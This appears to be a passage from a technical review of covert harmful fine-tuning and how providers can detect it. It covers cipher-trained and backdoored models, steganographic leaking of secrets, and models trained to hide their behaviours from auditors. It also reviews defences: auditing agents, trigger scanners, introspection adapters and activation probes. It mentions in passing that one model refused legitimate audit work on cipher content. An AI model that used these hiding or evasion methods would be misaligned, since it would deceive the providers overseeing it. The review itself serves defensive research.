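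If the required bucket already contains the base model's favourite token, nothing has to change. Otherwise, the most probable token in the required bucket has to become at least as probable as every other token. The smallest change that achieves this lowers the tokens above it and raises it until they all tie. The tied value *r* is the geometric mean of their original probabilities. The other tokens keep theirs, and the new total, *Z*, comes to less than 1, so dividing everything by *Z* restores a proper distribution. The divergence at that step is then exactly ln(1/*Z*). With *P* for the base model and *Q* for the tuned one, the average over all buckets satisfies

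E[*D*(*Q*‖*P*)] ≥ ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · E[ln(1/*Z*)].

In the paper's worked example, the most likely token has probability 0.5, the token to be promoted has 0.3, and all others share 0.2. The tied value is √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.387, which makes *Z* about 0.974. With 1,024 buckets, the bound is about 0.026 nats per token. Hiding ten bits per token would therefore change the model's output distribution very little, and Westphal and colleagues say the change is much smaller than the drift they expect from fine-tuning.

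The second bound limits how low the tuned model's perplexity can be on the base model's most likely tokens. When the required bucket excludes the most likely token, the best compromise splits the probability evenly between that token and the required one. When the bucket includes it, the tuned model can predict it with certainty. Averaging the two cases gives a perplexity of at least 2^((*n*−1)/*n*), where *n* is the number of buckets. This bound is 1.41 for two buckets and stays below 2 however many bits each token encodes.

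### Checking the worked case

The worked case assumes that the promoted token always has a probability of 0.3, but with 1,024 buckets this can be true of only one. One bucket holds the most likely token, another holds the runner-up, and the remaining 1,022 share a probability of 0.2. If they share it evenly, the best token in each has a probability of about 0.0002. Promoting such a token means lowering both of the likely tokens until all three are tied. The tied value falls to about 0.031, *Z* falls to 0.29, and the divergence rises to about 1.23 nats. The average over all 1,024 buckets is also about 1.23 nats, nearly 50 times the published figure, and an uneven split would increase it further.

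The theorem still holds, since only the example is wrong. The assumption is more reasonable with two buckets. If the runner-up always falls in the other bucket, the bound is 0.013 nats per token, or 0.41 nats for 32 tokens that carry a 32-bit secret. Encoding a secret is harder in real prose, because many tokens have only one sensible continuation, such as the second half of a long word. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 and the required token 0.005, promoting the required token changes the distribution by about 1.9 nats.

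A small KL divergence can also accompany an almost complete change of text. In the worked case, the two leading tokens end up tied at about 0.40 each, and the model has to break the tie in the attacker's favour. The base model would always write its most likely token, while the tuned model writes a different one in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. An inspector comparing the answers would therefore see different words almost everywhere, even though the probabilities had barely moved. That alone would not prove harmful fine-tuning, since innocent fine-tuning also changes answers, but the change is much easier to see in the text than in the KL divergence.

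Many services also draw each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the top one. A required token that only tied for the top would then be drawn only about 40% of the time. Raising its probability from 0.3 to 0.99, so that the message arrives reliably, shifts the output distribution by about 1.1 nats. The models that Westphal and colleagues trained seem to make the required tokens much more likely than a tie would, because switching from the top token to moderately random sampling changed the share of correct bits by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

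An attacker also cannot reach both minima at once. In the worked example, the even split that minimises perplexity has a divergence of 0.26 nats, ten times the minimum. The distribution with the smallest divergence has a perplexity of 2.5, which is above the second bound. Checking both measures therefore constrains the attacker somewhat more than either bound suggests.

Lower bounds describe the best that an attacker might achieve. Westphal and colleagues measured how far several leaking models actually drifted. Ministral 8B wrote noticeably worse text when training had changed all its weights. The other models' text stayed about as coherent as before, while perplexity and KL divergence rose more clearly. The team considers these rises typical of heavy fine-tuning, but it takes the typical range from a 2023 paper on training from human preferences, not from innocent models tuned on the same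 base. Their conclusion that drift cannot separate leaking models from innocent ones is plausible, given how much innocent fine-tuning changes a model. A direct test would be to fine-tune many models of both kinds and compare their scores.

### What hiding costs the model

Hiding information restricts a model's choice of words, which can make the model worse at other tasks. Westphal and colleagues measured this decline on four standard tests of knowledge and common sense. They trained some models only to hide secrets and others on a mix of hiding secrets and ordinary instructions and answers. Each range below covers four versions of the hiding method.

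| Model and training | Points lost, hiding alone | Points lost, ordinary data mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, adapter | 9.1–18.1 | 2.7–7.3 |
| Ministral 8B, adapter | 9.9–19.4 | 3.3–4.9 |
| Llama 8B, all weights | 14.7–19.5 | 6.6–11.6 |
| Ministral 8B, all weights | 31.3–33.0 | 20.3–24.9 |

A 30-point loss would be obvious to any provider who ran a benchmark, but a 3-point loss would not, because the benignly fine-tuned Llama 2 model also lost about 2 points. Adding ordinary data generally did not make the leak less reliable, so an attacker has little reason to leave that data out.

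The attacker recovered the whole 32-bit secret in only 9% to 78% of cases on familiar kinds of prompt, depending on the model and method. The lowest rates came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama that was trained on only a fifteenth as many examples. Some models almost entirely stopped leaking on unfamiliar prompts, and the recovery rate for one version of Ministral fell from 75% to 2%.

More recent models lose less performance. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, trained adapters for five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, again with ordinary data mixed in. Average scores on six benchmarks fell by 0.8 points (Phi-4 14B) to 6.4 points (Ministral 8B). The attacker recovered the whole secret in 37.5% to 61.5% of cases. These rates partly reflect the researchers' decision to stop training at about 50% recovery, so they do not show how high recovery could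 have gone.

The average can hide uneven losses across tests. Meier and colleagues tested their leaking models on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions about its output. When training changed all the weights, Llama 8B lost up to 19.4% on IFEval and Ministral 8B lost 55.3%, while Llama held its level on two other tests. This makes sense because a model that has to write an answer in an exact form has no spare choices in which to hide anything. A provider could look for this pattern instead of a low average, but innocent fine-tuning can also lower IFEval scores, so the pattern would first need testing on innocent jobs.

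Models that answer in cipher lose some ability because they have to reason in a form that was rare in their original training. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4 working in cipher did better on a set of science questions than Llama 2 70B working in plain English, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored close to chance in the same cipher. In CIFR, only a simple version of RSA and an autokey cipher were too hard for Llama 3.1 70B, and Youstra and colleagues expect future models to learn more sophisticated ciphers. Larger models also lose less ability in cipher, and today's commercial models are far more capable than any of these, so the loss has probably shrunk. A provider should not count on it to deter or expose attackers.

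### Detectors that read only the text

A simpler method is to compare only the text the models write, without using probabilities. Meier and colleagues asked three annotators to pick out texts from their leaking models and took the majority answer. Given one leaking and one clean text, the annotators chose correctly in 86% of cases for Ministral and 91% for Llama. When they judged texts one at a time, they were right in 80% and 79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The usual clues were odd spellings and capital letters. The annotators knew that some of the texts came from a compromised model, so an unsuspecting reader would probably notice less. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which describes the models as able to evade human detection.

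*STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) is a newer test that uses an automatic detector. The researchers took 104 answers from ordinary Qwen and Mistral models and made three more versions of each, using a different method to hide a message in each version. One method controlled the choice of tokens and carried one bit per token. Another swapped words for synonyms and carried one to four bits per answer. The third inserted invisible characters carrying eight bits, mainly as a check on the set-up. The detector combined 17 measurements, most of them based on the probabilities that two other small language models assigned to the text, and the researchers tested it on topics that were not in its training data. A separate scan checked for invisible characters.

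The detector's AUROC was 0.986 for controlled tokens and 0.725 for synonyms. Dimgba and Williams also set a threshold meant to flag about 1% of clean answers, and it flagged one of the 104. At that threshold, the detector caught only 51 of the 104 token messages (49%), despite the high AUROC, and one of the synonym messages. A more sensitive threshold caught many more token messages but also flagged 35 of the 104 clean answers, too many for any provider to accept.

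The study used off-the-shelf models rather than fine-tuned ones. Software hid messages by controlling a model's choices or editing its finished answers, and each clean text came from the same model as its altered versions. A fine-tuning provider would face a harder problem because clean answers would come from thousands of differently tuned models. The detector had also learned from examples of the methods it was tested on. However, a provider has the exact base model, while this detector relied on two small models that had not written any of the answers.

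### Capacity and detectability across attacks

The attacks vary in how much hidden information they carry. Davies and colleagues tested both extremes by giving a monitor single exchanges with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and asking it to flag anything suspicious. Some of these models wrote coded answers, while others answered multiple-choice questions with one of four ordinary-looking replies, which carries only two bits.

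| What the model or software hides | Hidden information | Detection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers in code | The full answer | 66–77% blocked | Davies and colleagues |
| A message spread over tokens | 1 bit per token | 49% flagged, at a 1% false positive rate | Dimgba and Williams |
| A message in synonyms | 1–4 bits per answer | 1% flagged, at the same rate | Dimgba and Williams |
| A choice among four ordinary replies | 2 bits per answer | Monitor cost the attacker 0–16 points of correct answers | Davies and colleagues |

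The rows come from different models and detectors, so only comparisons within one study are fair. Both studies found that the attack with less capacity was much harder to detect. This agrees with the general lesson of the square root law, although neither experiment meets the law's assumptions.

However, detectability depends on the method of hiding as well as its capacity. The invisible characters in STEGOGUARD-LM carried only eight bits per answer, and a simple scan found every one. The two CIFR ciphers that produce ordinary-looking text have about the same capacity, yet the frontier monitor caught far more prompts in one than in the other.

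Low capacity still limits what an attacker can do. A 32-bit secret would take 16 replies at two bits each, and a 2,000-letter page of instructions would take about 1,000, even at one bit per letter. An attacker may accept this if the alternative is to get nothing. Dimgba and Williams used a set of 48 answers to simulate attackers who could change methods when a message failed to arrive. These attackers delivered 12 messages in the last round, compared with 6 for those who kept to one method, and every success used synonyms. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

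Comparing outputs can in principle expose even a reply that hides only two bits in its phrasing. Suppose the base model uses each of four phrasings equally often, while the tuned model picks the phrasing according to the right answer to the question. Over many questions each phrasing still appears about a quarter of the time, so counting them reveals nothing unusual. But on any single question the tuned model always uses the same phrasing, so its outputs diverge from the base model's by ln 4, or 1.39 nats. An honest customer who trains a model to use one phrasing for every question causes the same divergence. To distinguish the two cases, the provider would have to ask several questions of the kind the attacker trained on and notice that the phrasing changes with the right answer.

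## Questioning the fine-tuned model

A provider has to know what kind of question an attacker trained the model on to ask the same kind. Elicitation means querying a model in a way that makes a hidden behaviour appear. After covert harmful fine-tuning, it usually requires the attacker's key, which may be a cipher, trigger phrase or special instruction that the model has learned to respond to.

### Why ordinary safety tests miss the behaviour

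A standard safety test sends a model harmful requests in plain language and counts how many it answers. A model that misbehaves only in enciphered conversations passes such a test, however long it is. Guessing the cipher's key is rarely practical. Even a cipher that just swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, and the provider doesn't know that the attacker used a cipher of that type.

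In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested eight maliciously fine-tuned models on HEx-PHI, a list of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. The models looked relatively safe when they received the requests as written, but proved severely misaligned when the researchers encoded the requests or added whatever trigger or instruction the attack relied on.

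Attackers don't always manage to hide the behaviour from plain-language tests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with planted triggers, some of which switched off a model's refusals. With the most effective of these triggers, Gemma 12B answered 79% of harmful requests, but it also answered 45% without any trigger, so a routine test would reveal the problem. Llama 70B answered 40% with the trigger and none without it, so the same test would not reveal anything wrong.

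A provider can look for the key in the training file, in what the model has memorised, or in the model's own description of its behaviour. Researchers have tried all three, and the best-tested results so far come from the training file.

### An auditor with the data and both models

Egler and colleagues used an auditing agent, a language model with tools that investigates a fine-tuning job. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. It had no extra training, and its instructions didn't describe any particular attack. It had to score each job's risk from 0 (no risk) to 10 (highly dangerous) before the customer could use the fine-tuned model.

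The 13 test models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. Two of the eight malicious models answered harmful requests in code, one in a code that looks like gibberish and the other in one that reads as verse. Two more stopped refusing requests when given a particular system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Another was tuned on a file in which only 1% of the examples were adversarial.

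Two of the remaining models had learned to write insecure code, one of them only after a trigger phrase. Training a model to write insecure code can also make it behave harmfully outside coding, an effect called emergent misalignment. The eighth model had been trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model. This is subliminal learning, in which bad behaviour passes from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it.

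OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of these eight training files. It flagged some examples in the file with 1% adversarial data, but none of the adversarial ones.

The five benign models were fine-tuned on general instructions, ordinary helpful answers, the role of proteins in disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching. Several were deliberately difficult cases, since an auditor could easily mistake an unfamiliar language or insecure code for an attack.

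The auditor had six tools. It could read training examples one at a time, get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model, send any prompt to the tuned and base models, and run Python code. It could also run HEx-PHI as written, or an adapted version for which it supplied a system prompt and code to encode the requests and decode the answers. The researchers ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of innocent ones per set.

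| Tools available to the auditor | Detection rate, no false positives | Detection rate, 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Standard harm test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and querying | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Data, querying and standard harm test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 0.849 |
| Data, querying and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 0.833 |
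| Data, querying and adapted harm test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools (with the adapted test in place of the standard one) | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

An auditor that could only query the models did barely better than chance, because it had no clue to the key and so asked the wrong questions. The standard harm test did better, presumably because some of the eight attacks also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests in plain language. The training data was the most useful single source of evidence.

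With the training data alone, the auditor's detection rate at 1% false positives was 23.1%. It fell slightly, to 20.3%, when the auditor could also query the model freely, but rose to 47.7% when the auditor could also run the whole harm test in a form suggested by the training examples. Questioning the model can therefore roughly double the detection rate, but it is almost useless without the training data.

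This auditor questioned the fine-tuned model to check its guesses about what the model would learn from the training file, though an ideal reader of the file would not need to.

### Learning a code from the training file

In one published audit, which involved the cipher that looks like gibberish, the auditor worked out the substitution from three training examples. It then encoded a question about making a bomb and sent it to the base and tuned models. The base model replied that the message seemed to be scrambled and asked for clarification. The tuned model replied in the same cipher, and the auditor decoded a harmful answer.

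The base model's confusion matters because a capable model might decode a simple cipher without special training, and its answer would then prove nothing about the customer. Here the two replies showed that fine-tuning had taught the model the cipher and made it willing to answer harmful questions in it.

Egler and colleagues think models have gained the ability to learn ciphers from a few examples since Halawi and colleagues published the original attack in 2024. However, both codes come from that 2024 paper, so Sonnet 4 may have read about them during training. An attacker's private code would be a fairer test. Egler and colleagues suspect that prior exposure also contributed to the risk scores of the insecure-code model with a trigger, which were among the highest, because Sonnet 4 had probably trained on documents about such "sleeper agents".

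The auditor had more trouble with the code that reads as verse, because it had to keep track of a longer passage to write or read it. It succeeded in some audits, using Python to decode the replies. When it read only a few examples, it often missed the attack in the file with 1% adversarial data. It found that attack with the help of the summary, which covers every example.

Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate. When the auditor did detect it, this was often because the training prompts called for only numbers. The auditor interpreted this as an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, tried the same wording with harmful requests, and got harmful answers. Egler and colleagues consider this attack less likely in practice because the attacker may need a misaligned model of the same architecture to generate the numbers.

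With all tools and a 1% false positive rate, the auditor detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. But the eight don't include the attack by Davies and colleagues in which a model conveys its answer by choosing among ordinary-looking replies, or any model that leaks secrets. To detect either, the auditor would have to notice a pattern across many harmless examples, and its difficulty with subliminal learning suggests it would struggle.

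### High scores for innocent models

With all tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate but only 6.2% with no false positives. One innocent audit accounts for the difference. The threshold for the 1% rate was a score of 9, and 90 of the 160 malicious audits and one of the 100 innocent ones reached it. Excluding the innocent audit would require a threshold of 10, which only ten malicious audits reached.

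Figures at these very low rates therefore depend heavily on luck. The 45.3% for the smaller set of tools is well above 6.2%, but one unusual audit could have reversed the order. The AUROC, which is less sensitive to single audits, is also higher for the smaller set, at 0.865 against 0.811.

Giving the auditor more tools raised the scores of some innocent models, often for defensible reasons. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or useful. An auditor that can tailor its questions is more likely to notice when innocent fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards. But the auditor gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

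Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a good enough auditor can break the safeguards of an innocent model. Its harmful answers then show only that it can be misused, which is true of every model to some extent. To blame the customer, the provider needs evidence that fine-tuning made the misuse easier and that the training data was meant to do so. Sending the same prompts to the base model helps establish whether fine-tuning made misuse easier, but provides no evidence of intent.

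*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents an audit method for models poisoned on particular tasks. The method looks for tasks on which a model keeps inserting the same content into its answers, so ordinary writing habits can cause false alarms. In three rounds of tests on 48 unpoisoned models, each tuned for a different task, it raised four false alarms. Three came from one model that had learned to use the word "record" in almost every sentence it wrote for its task, where the base model never used it. A customer who trains a model on a house style could easily set off the same alarm.

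Egler and colleagues' 1% rate comes from repeated audits of only five innocent models, so it could be far off for a provider whose customers fine-tune models for other purposes.

### Pooling ten audits

The same model can get quite different scores in separate audits, partly because an auditor may fixate on a few examples. Egler and colleagues therefore had another auditor read the conclusions of ten audits of the same job. This auditor could also read the full transcripts and question the models again before giving a final score. All the auditors could see the training data and query the models freely, but they had none of the other tools.

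Pooling ten audits of the same model raised detection at zero false positives from 5.6% for a single audit to 49.4%. At a 5% false positive rate, the gain was much smaller, from 40.4% to 55.8%. This pattern makes sense if pooling mainly removes outliers. Zero false positives requires a threshold above the highest score any innocent model received, so one misjudged audit out of 100 can raise the threshold enough to miss many harmful models. When the other nine audits of the same model disagree with the misjudged one, the final auditor can discount it.

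Pooling cannot correct a mistake that all ten audits share. If none of them works out the code, the final auditor has nothing to combine. If Kashmiri training weakens refusals, all ten may find the same weakness. This may be why detection stayed near 50% even when the researchers allowed more false positives.

Cost is not a serious obstacle to auditing. A single audit that used the data and queried the model took about 24 turns and several minutes. It cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would add roughly a tenth to the price of a job.

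The choice of auditor also matters. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of malicious jobs, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B gave innocent models low scores but could not elicit the harmful behaviour from malicious ones. The researchers avoided Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with explicit cipher content, so a provider may have to relax these safeguards for its own auditor. Today's models are much more capable than any of these and can probably read more codes, but they are probably also better at making innocent models misbehave. Attackers may also learn to distract the auditor, although the researchers' own attempts failed.

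### Recovering a trigger from the model

Someone who downloads a tuned model doesn't have its training file, so they have to look for the key in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that does this for backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The scanner relies on the fact that such models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor.

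The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model selects words, and many of the outputs resemble training examples. In tests on 12 small Phi-4 models, the training examples that leaked most often all contained the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and collects pieces of text that recur within the largest group.

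Next it tests short sequences from these pieces as possible triggers by placing each one before a few ordinary questions. It gives every candidate *x* a score

*L*(*x*) = *γL*_attention + *δL*_entropy + *ζL*_divergence,

averaged over the questions, where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weights. The attention term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the question. The entropy term is low when the model becomes unusually certain of what to write. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable. A real trigger tends to have all three effects, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. Finally it checks whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's answers.

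The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It often didn't need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

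Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary for a general audience, says the method works best when a trigger always produces the same response. The method needs the model's files.

This method is poorly suited to detecting covert ciphers because they have no fixed trigger phrase. Every encoded request looks different, and the answers vary with the question. The model might still leak encoded training examples, but a provider already has those. The scanner would be more useful to the victim of a published model, although a model that leaks any secret in its prompt may have no trigger to find.

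*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a trigger defined by meaning instead of exact words. The model's backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This suggests that the scanner would have very little relevant text to work with, though the paper did not run the full scanner.

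Another approach is to try possible triggers one by one. Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender who knows which harmful behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor the base model. For each model, they inserted about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three methods that searched for a trigger by gradually improving a prompt never found it and instead produced generic ways round the model's safeguards.

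The token search's success is less impressive because the researchers had added the real trigger to the candidate list and placed every candidate where the real trigger belonged. Even with this help, the search takes about 3.6 million queries per model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens also allows ten billion two-token triggers, far too many to try.

A harmful answer doesn't prove that someone planted the token that produced it. On one Llama 8B model, the median random token got past the safeguards in 53% of cases. The defender's guess could be less exact when the trigger had a meaning. When the trigger was a reference to Joe Biden, the names of other prominent US politicians worked up to 97% of the time.

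### Training models to report what they learned

*Introspection Adapters* avoids the search for a key by having the tuned model describe its own behaviour. Models do this unreliably without training, so the researchers make several hundred fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest house. They then train a single LoRA adapter, a small add-on that makes any of these versions correctly answer questions about its unusual behaviour.

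*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), a follow-up, writes a tuned model's weights as *θ*₀ + *τ*, where *θ*₀ is the base model and *τ* is everything that fine-tuning changed. The adapter is trained to make the model describe the effect of *τ* in words. Each training step adjusts the adapter to make the correct description more probable, by reducing the average of −ln *p*(description | question) across many tuned models. The tuned models' own weights stay fixed.

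A further stage of training aims to reduce false reports. The adapter describes models it has not yet trained on, and another language model grades the descriptions from 1 to 10. The adapter then learns to prefer descriptions graded 7 or higher over those graded at least two points lower.

The researchers tested the method on covert fine-tuning using their nine cipher-trained models. They asked each one a fixed set of questions with the adapter attached, and another model condensed the answers into five guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was correct in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models had a correct guess in at least one of their five runs. The adapter had never been trained on encoded text or on models that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

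The reports described the model's willingness to comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. The researchers attribute this to the cipher's name appearing only in the users' messages, which the model had not learned to write. A provider would therefore get a warning but would still have to find the cipher in the training file to confirm the warning.

This result's main weakness is that it has no false positive rate. The researchers say that the adapter often reports behaviours from its training set that a model doesn't have, and they had no benign versions of Llama 70B for comparison. "Complies with harmful requests" is also a fairly obvious guess, and the method allows five guesses. In a separate test, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, but also in 15.8% of answers from similar models that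 did not.

Reducing these false reports may also reduce detection. When the researchers included models with harmless roles in the adapter's training, its reports of harmful behaviours in one set of test models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm.

The method suits a provider with one base model and thousands of fine-tuning jobs, because it takes a lot of resources to set up but few to apply. It also works better on larger models. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new behaviours of familiar types rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Much smaller adapters also worked fairly well, which suggests that the tuned models already represent what they have learned and need only a small change to describe it.

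The adapter can also learn to answer yes or no when asked about a specific behaviour, and it was right more than 90% of the time in one experiment. A provider could use this to ask every tuned model whether it answers harmful requests in cipher. Yes-or-no answers would make false alarms easy to count, but the provider would need to test the question on both cipher-trained models and harmlessly tuned ones before relying on the answers.

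### Auditing without the training data

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of auditors that have no training file. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each version and set of tools.

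The auditor guessed the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. This is far better than the 1.4% for querying in the fine-tuning study, but the two tasks are very different. The auditor knows that every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so false alarms carry no penalty. Many of the behaviours also appear in everyday conversation, unlike answers in cipher.

The best tool, which raised the success rate to 58.0%, has another model write a wide variety of text openings, which the tested model then continues as plain text outside the usual chat format. A related tool, which reached 53.2%, makes the tested model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. It worked especially well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because the invented users tended to say that they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the key that triggered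 this behavior, much as leaked training examples do for Microsoft's scanner. The tool worked even on a version trained only on the assistant's replies, not the users' messages.

An auditor with an introspection adapter succeeded in 59% of runs on the same benchmark. *Introspection Adapters* reports 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues' own figure is 58.0%, which would reduce the adapter's lead to about one percentage point.

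Extra tools sometimes made the auditor worse, as they had in the fine-tuning study. One tool altered the tested model's internal state to make it more honest, and the success rate dropped to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on those. Auditors also neglected a useful tool that had a model continue plain text. When they had to write the openings themselves, they never used it in two thirds of runs.

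Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The rate fell to 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points for this group. Customers of a fine-tuning API also usually train on example conversations, so the hardest group is probably closer to what a provider would face.

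Tools that read or alter the model's internal state had equally uneven results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but did slightly worse than conversation alone on models with the stronger training against confessing. However, the auditor in these tests had to interpret long, noisy readings itself. A detector trained to find one particular signal in a model's activations avoids that step.

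## Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to 2016, when researchers used it to find out what information a network's layers contained. Probes have since become safety monitors, partly because they reuse numbers the model has already computed and so need much less computation than having a second model read the text.

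Probes are a natural choice for detecting covert fine-tuning, because they may be able to read the meaning of a coded question from the activations of a model that has learned to decode it. Researchers have built two detectors on this idea. One checks each prompt for coded harmful requests, and the other checks the whole model for signs that it leaks secrets.

### CIFR's probe for single prompts

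Youstra and colleagues built the first detector and tested it on CIFR, their benchmark of cipher-trained and innocently tuned models. The probe reads the activations *h* of the last token at layer 32 of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. In its standard form, such a probe computes

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The result lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. A provider could reject anything above one threshold and send a middle range to a human reviewer. The choice of layer matters little. Most of the middle layers worked about as well, and only those near the start and end of the network did worse.

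A probe trained on a single fine-tuned model might learn that model's quirks. Youstra and colleagues therefore trained one probe on pooled activations from eight fine-tuning jobs, four of them harmless and four with different ciphers. They consider this pooling key to the probe's success on ciphers it had not seen. For comparison, they also asked each tuned model to judge its own prompts and told it to watch for encoded messages.

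| Test prompts | Probe accuracy | Tuned model judging itself |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the four training ciphers | 100% | 87.4–99.9% |
| Harmful, in a new cipher that produces gibberish, from a familiar family | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Harmful, in a new cipher that produces verse, from a familiar family | 99.3% | 88.5% |
| Harmful, in a cipher from a new family | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Plain text, to innocently tuned models | 99.6–100% | 86.0–99.9% |

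The probe's main advantage over the frontier monitor is on the two ciphers that produce ordinary-looking text. It caught 100% and 99.3% of the prompts in these ciphers, while the monitor, which reads only the text, missed many in both.

The probe unexpectedly did worst on a close relative of two training ciphers and better on the cipher from a new family. That family may not be entirely new, since Youstra and colleagues describe the cipher as a simple substitution cipher, and three of the four training ciphers also replace characters one at a time. Because the test included only one unseen family, the 99.5% result is weak evidence of how well the probe would do on codes that work in some other way.

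Youstra and colleagues also varied the number of cipher families in the training data. A probe trained only on plain text had limited ability to detect harm in unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one cipher family improved detection dramatically, and each further family helped a little more. They infer that models represent harm independently of the cipher. But every encoded prompt in the training data was harmful, so the probe may have learned to detect encoding instead.

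### Harm or encoding

A perfect score on CIFR cannot distinguish a probe that flags only harmful prompts from one that flags any prompt that is harmful or encoded. Both would correctly classify the three kinds of prompt in the benchmark, which are plain harmless, plain harmful and encoded harmful. Only the second would flag harmless encoded prompts, which CIFR leaves out.

The jump after adding one cipher family could mean that the extra examples helped the probe find a general representation of harm, or that they taught it to classify text as harmful because it is encoded.

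CIFR also gave encoded prompts only to cipher-trained models and plain prompts only to innocently tuned ones, so its results don't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model. The probe might be responding to some general effect of cipher training on a model's activations. If so, a provider could identify a cipher-trained model by asking it ordinary English questions, without needing the cipher. Youstra and colleagues did not test cipher-trained models on such questions.

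The gap is common in research on encoded prompts. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it can conceal. They used look-alike characters to disguise 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, then counted how many of each kind four models refused.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
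|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

The four models look nearly the same on encoded harmful requests. The last column shows that Llama refused all encoded requests, including harmless ones, while Qwen still distinguished harmful from harmless fairly well. Most of Llama's change came from the standard instructions around each request, which stated that the text was encoded. With those instructions around plain text, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests. These figures measure refusals by models that hadn't been tuned on the encoding, so they don't carry over to CIFR's probe. But a probe that flagged encoded requests whether or not they were harmful would also have scored 99% on the harmful prompts alone.

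Zhang and colleagues also tried to explain their results with probes but withdrew the attempt. They report, among other problems, that text length alone was enough to separate their two sets of prompts, so a probe could beat chance without using the content. The same risk exists in CIFR, because encoded text usually takes more tokens than the plain text it stands for.

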